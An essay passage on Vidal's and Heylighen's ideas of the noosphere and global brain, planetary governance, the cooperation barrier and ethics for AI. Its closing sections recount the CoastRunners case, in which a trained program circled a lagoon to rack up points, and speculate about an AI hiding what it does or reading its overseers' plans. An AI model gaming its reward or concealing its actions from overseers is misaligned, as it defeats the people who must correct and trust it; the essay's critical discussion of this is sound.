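The agents can also test their ideas with a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof. People may choose the problem, but the cycle of guessing and correcting can then run entirely inside a data centre. In mathematics, at least, this is closer to Chalmers's sealed machine than to a global brain. In medicine and engineering, an AI still depends on people and equipment all over the world. A drug trial, for example, takes as long as the patients take to respond.

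More than a billion people now use AI, which is the scale a global brain needs. But the strongest models belong to a few companies, and users may now ask one of those models a question instead of asking another person. Under the Brussels model, this could go further, because a link gains weight whenever the receiver benefits from a challenge. A system that could profit from almost any question would gain weight on almost every link, while links to human experts would weaken as people stopped using them. Heylighen proposed the rule to explain a brain without a centre, but it could also create one very large hub.

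Such a hub would undermine one of the network's main strengths. Heylighen told the summer school that self-organising networks are robust because other parts take over when some fail, as new editors replace those who leave Wikipedia. This works less well if most of the traffic passes through one model. An error in that model would reach everyone at once, and the people who used to answer the questions might be out of practice.

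Schneider's expectation of "one or more" global brain networks seems closer to the present situation than either a single machine or a single planetary mind. Several companies could each run a powerful model at the centre of its own network of users, devices and software. A company that retrained its model could change how hundreds of millions of people solve their problems.

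## AI and world government in Vidal's account of the noosphere

If a few companies can change how hundreds of millions of people solve their problems, it matters who governs those companies. *What is the Noosphere?*, which Vidal drafted in 2021 and published in 2024, is about what a planet would need to work as one organism. AI has only a small part in it. The biggest thing he finds missing is a way for the planet to make decisions.

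### Two meanings of "noosphere"

The biologist Julian Huxley complained that Teilhard had never properly defined the noosphere. The word could mean all thinking people and the relations between them, or the systems of thought that people live in, as fish live in the sea. Vidal tries to clear this up with James Miller's living systems theory, the source of the twenty functions that Vidal and Kadian looked for in double stars. Miller applied the theory to systems from cells to groups of nations, and assigned each function to a subsystem. Eight subsystems handle matter and energy, ten handle information, and the boundary and the reproducer handle both.

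The noosphere is a planetary superorganism, with ports and sewers as well as libraries, if it includes all twenty subsystems, and a sphere of mind if it includes only the ten that handle information. The table lists those ten. Miller chose the examples to illustrate organisations above the level of the nation, except for the timer example, which is Vidal's.

| Subsystem | Job | Example |
|---|---|---|
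| Input transducer | Brings in information from outside | News services |
| Internal transducer | Reports changes inside the system | International inspectors |
| Channel and net | Carries information around | Universal Postal Union |
| Timer | Coordinates when things happen | Satellite navigation |
| Decoder | Translates incoming information for internal use | Translation services |
| Associator | Learns by connecting pieces of information | An international university |
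| Memory | Stores information | United Nations library |
| Decider | Directs the whole system | Council of Ministers of the European Communities |
| Encoder | Translates internal information for outsiders | UN Office of Public Information |
| Output transducer | Sends information out | Spokesman for the Warsaw Pact |

Unlike a group of nations, a planet has no neighbours to talk to, so its encoder and output transducer would have little use unless someone near another star is listening. Vidal takes that possibility seriously and suggests that a mature noosphere might try to contact others.

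Vidal finds fourteen of the twenty functions in Teilhard's 1947 essay, and concludes that Teilhard usually meant the superorganism. The count is a little generous, because Vidal uses one phrase about radio and television networks for two functions, and Teilhard's "decider" is only a prediction that mankind will awaken "tomorrow" to a "panorganized" world. Teilhard left out the extruder, the subsystem that gets rid of waste.

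What counts as waste depends on where we draw the organism's boundary. If the boundary surrounds humanity alone, oil comes from outside and smoke goes back there, so burning oil seems neither to deplete the organism nor to pollute it. Vidal wants to draw the boundary around the whole planet. Fossil fuels are then a limited reserve inside the organism, like body fat, and the Sun is the outside source of energy.

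This argument is in both the draft and the published article. The draft's abstract mentioned a more speculative idea, a "planetary heart" that Vidal thought might grow out of lasting cooperation. The published abstract leaves this out but still mentions planetary consciousness and the search for other noospheres.

### The timer and the decider

Miller's timer signals when the rest of a system should start, stop or change pace. Vidal considers this function fully implemented on Earth by satellite navigation. The satellites carry atomic clocks and broadcast the time, and a receiver calculates its position from how long the signals take to arrive. Phone networks and electricity grids use the same signals to synchronize. Vidal lists the American, Russian and European systems, and China's BeiDou is a fourth. He asks whether having several systems is wasteful or makes the planet more robust, since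 the others could still provide the time if two failed.

Vidal finds the decider function, by contrast, largely missing. The United Nations is an obvious candidate, but any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto binding action.

The planet has a timer but no decider because everyone gains from agreeing on the time, whereas a decider has to settle questions on which interests conflict, such as who should burn less coal. Hardly anyone gains from having the wrong time, so rival powers can build separate systems and still keep their clocks very close together. Success with the timer is therefore poor evidence that a decider will follow.

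Vidal's position on world government is not entirely settled. He hopes for "functional global governance" in both versions of the article. But he added a warning to the published version that "traditional centralized design, planning and control are unlikely to be appropriate and effective", so he probably does not want a single world authority.

Heylighen and colleagues, including Vidal, are less worried about the lack of a central decision-maker. They point out that food, goods and energy circulate around the world without a world government, because demand in one place draws supplies from another. This works for bananas because the buyer pays the grower. But demand for bananas won't fix the damage from the ship's exhaust, which the buyer seldom pays for in full.

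### The cooperation barrier

Vidal describes the noosphere as "first and foremost a major evolutionary transition". Earlier transitions include the origins of complex cells, multicellular organisms and cultural transmission. This time the separate units are mainly nation-states.

The main obstacle is what the evolutionary theorist John Stewart calls the cooperation barrier. A group does well when its members cooperate, but each member can do even better by taking the benefits without contributing. Vidal argues that a transition succeeds only if a new layer of control suppresses this free riding. Members can then specialise, as a cell in the retina can stop digesting food because other cells reliably feed it.

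States have occasionally overcome the free-rider problem without a world government to force them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 led them to phase out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members later helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. These measures made joining more attractive than free riding, and every UN member state eventually joined.

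Vidal considers an objection from evolutionary theory. Competition between groups can favour cooperation, since a body whose cells work together will usually outlive one full of cheating cells. But Earth's noosphere has no rivals, so if it fails, no better version on a neighbouring planet will survive and reproduce in its place.

One of his answers is to simulate the competition on a computer. Researchers could model many global futures with different institutions and see which institutions survive. But this selects institutions that do well in the model. If the programmers overlook some way of cheating, the simulation may favour an institution that has no defence against it.

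Another answer is Stewart's idea of a "vertical market", in which people trade laws, tax systems, education programmes and other components of government. A country with excellent schools might sell its system to a country with poor ones. There is only one planet, but it has nearly two hundred countries, so there would be real competition. But tax havens already compete in something like this market, by selling a way to free-ride on other countries. The market would need a decider to determine which products to ban.

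Vidal also suggests using the design principles that Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues drew from groups that manage shared resources well. Ostrom studied fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots and had a reason to chase off intruders on those days. These principles are the best tested of Vidal's suggestions, but Alanya had only about a hundred fishers, and they could see each other's boats. States have a harder time seeing what other states are building.

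### Planetary organs and political dangers

Comparing society to a body has an ugly history, and Vidal gives several examples. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa argued that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, because the whole body would die. The historian Chun-chieh Huang concluded that theories of the "body politic" in China served imperial oppression. Totalitarian leaders later used the language of health and parasites to justify atrocities.

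More recent writers have also reached conclusions that shock Vidal. Gregory Stock, who popularised the idea of a global superorganism in the 1990s, thought somebody might release a contagious infection to reduce human fertility. The anthropologist Robert Aunger wrote in 2017 that superorganism theory suggests it is legitimate to injure or kill outsiders, especially in conflicts between groups. Vidal blames such conclusions on applying the analogy too quickly and uncritically.

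Even a careful version of the analogy between a society and a body doesn't explain why a person has claims against society that a cell doesn't have against a body. Our bodies shed huge numbers of skin cells every day, and we don't think we have wronged them, so a person's claims have to come from somewhere other than biology.

Vidal also recognises that the theory is limited because Miller never dealt systematically with the immune system and biology has nothing equivalent to money. The first gap is a problem for Heylighen, who wants a global immune system to protect the network. In a society, somebody would have to decide which people or ideas such a system should treat as an infection.

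Although Vidal discusses planetary consciousness, he thinks survival functions should take priority over advanced mental ones, because humanity has not managed to stabilise the Earth's temperature the way warm-blooded animals control their own. He does think some work on both can go on at once.

Vidal coined the term "Anthropogaïa" for this task, combining the Greek for "human" with the name of the Earth goddess. In the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that living things and their surroundings regulate each other through feedback. For example, organisms change the composition of the air, and that composition affects which organisms thrive. Vidal adds humanity as a deliberate regulator of the living and non-living parts of the planet.

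Regulating the climate, like regulating a room with a thermostat, requires measurements, a target and a way to act on the difference. Scientists already measure carbon dioxide and temperature in great detail, and governments have agreed on climate targets but have been much less successful at making everyone act when the measurements miss them. Better sensors, or an AI that predicts the climate more accurately, would not by themselves solve that problem.

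### The parents of AI

Houle interviewed Vidal in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT was released, and Vidal was impressed by it. He told friends to ask it a very difficult question in a field they knew well, and reported that its answers were correct and insightful every time. His assessment was generous, since early versions of ChatGPT often invented facts and references.

Vidal argued that ChatGPT's intelligence was real in a practical sense because people could use what it wrote, even if its answers were imperfect. A pocket calculator and the chess program Deep Blue also work very differently from a human brain, and each outperforms people at its task. He observed that, like ChatGPT, they don't build models of the world by interacting with it as humans do.

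Houle suggested calling AI "technological intelligence", because the word "artificial" might make people distrust it. Vidal liked the name but doubted that anyone could get the world to switch. He proposed instead that people see creating AI, and the externalisation it involves, as an act of generosity, and that they try to be AI's parents rather than its opponents.

"Generosity" describes the giver's attitude but doesn't help much in predicting how the gift will behave. The comparison with parents is more useful, since parents are partly responsible for how their children turn out and know that their children will develop their own goals. But human children are born with much in common with their parents, whereas Vidal had just explained that AI has diverged from human thinking, which should make it harder to bring up. He ended the interview by asking, without answering, what it means to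 be a good parent to AI.

Vidal told Houle that a true planetary nervous system would have to "sense and govern all aspects of the global system", with both humans and AI involved. This sounds more like central control than the article he published a year later does. His doubts about handing every decision to AI applied mainly to the short term, so he left open the possibility that AI might eventually make many of the decisions.

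### Ethics for people, machines and institutions

People would have to decide what to teach such a child, and Vidal and Heylighen argue in *Ethics and Complexity*, a 2021 chapter, that the usual ethical theories are a poor guide. These theories mainly judge human behaviour, but robots, AI agents and organisations now face moral decisions too. Vidal and Heylighen also think the theories are modelled too closely on Newton's physics, with its fixed laws and predictable effects.

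They have a complaint about each theory:

- Ethics based on fixed rules fails when the world changes and the rules no longer fit.
- Consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, asks for predictions that nobody can make.
- Virtue ethics is closer to their own outlook, but it aims to produce good people rather than good organisations or technologies.
- Evolutionary ethics explains where our moral instincts came from, but instincts that suited small groups may not suit a planet.
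- Pragmatic ethics revises rules that work badly, but it doesn't settle what "badly" means.

They are unfair to consequentialists, who can work with probabilities, as doctors do when they choose a treatment. Their other criticism is stronger. They doubt that anyone can write down a clear and unchanging measure of benefit, because a goal may become irrelevant while people are still pursuing it.

Vidal and Heylighen see the basic problem of ethics as a conflict between parts and wholes. A cell that grows without restraint does well for a while, but the resulting tumour can kill the body. The task is to find rules and controls that let both the parts and the whole do well. In the preprint they wanted an ethics for "all moral agents", while the published abstract of *Ethics and Complexity* emphasizes the "interactions" between them more. They left their constructive proposals for a later paper.

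They also assert that nobody can stop technological progress, so the best we can do is regulate it carefully. This is too sweeping. The ozone treaty shows that governments can sometimes stop a particular technology, especially if they can detect its use and have a good substitute. Advanced AI is harder to stop because it is harder to detect and to replace.

### What coordination can and cannot fix

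Together, these texts present the control of AI largely as a problem of coordination among people, states and machines. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to test a new model thoroughly. Testing costs a company 3 units of profit, but it also makes an accident less likely, which is worth 2 units to each company because an accident would hurt them both. The table shows one company's gain or loss.

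| | The other company tests | The other company skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 1 | −1 |
| It skips testing | 2 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, the company gains 1 more by skipping the tests. Both companies therefore skip them and end up with 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had tested. A penalty of more than 1 for skipping makes testing the better choice in every case. Vidal thinks every major transition needs this kind of control. States could face the same choice, with the loss of trade or computer chips as the penalty.

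Even if the penalty works and everyone tests in good faith, an AI may still pursue a goal its makers never intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win races in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, and they trained it by rewarding it for points. The program instead found a lagoon and circled there, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

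The researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. Nobody was free-riding, so a treaty between rival laboratories would not have corrected the mistake. Vidal and Heylighen's doubts about any fixed measure of benefit help explain what went wrong, although the two were criticising a moral theory, not a method of training AI. The failure was easy to see in a boat race, but a similar one would be much harder to spot in a system that manages a power grid or advises a government, particularly if the system could hide what it was doing.

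Biology offers less help with this problem than the comparison with earlier transitions suggests. Cells in a body cooperate partly because nearly all of them carry the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps copies of its genes survive. People and AI systems have no such built-in common interest. Developers have to create one through training, and the concept of a cooperation barrier doesn't explain how to do that.

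Vidal's noosphere article and his interview with Houle barely discuss this problem. The April 2025 version of his working paper with Heylighen and Beigi does not discuss it, and gives an optimistic view of the noosphere's ability to cope with shocks. Vidal may say more in "Ethical Foundations for Artificial and Extraterrestrial Intelligence", a 2024 chapter with John Smart listed among his publications.

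Heylighen and colleagues base much of that optimism on the Covid pandemic, which killed millions of people and disrupted trade but, they say, caused no famine or lasting recession. Scientists around the world shared what they learned and developed vaccines in record time. This is a fair example of a network solving a problem that no member could have solved alone. But an AI with unintended goals, unlike the virus, might be able to read the scientists' plans.
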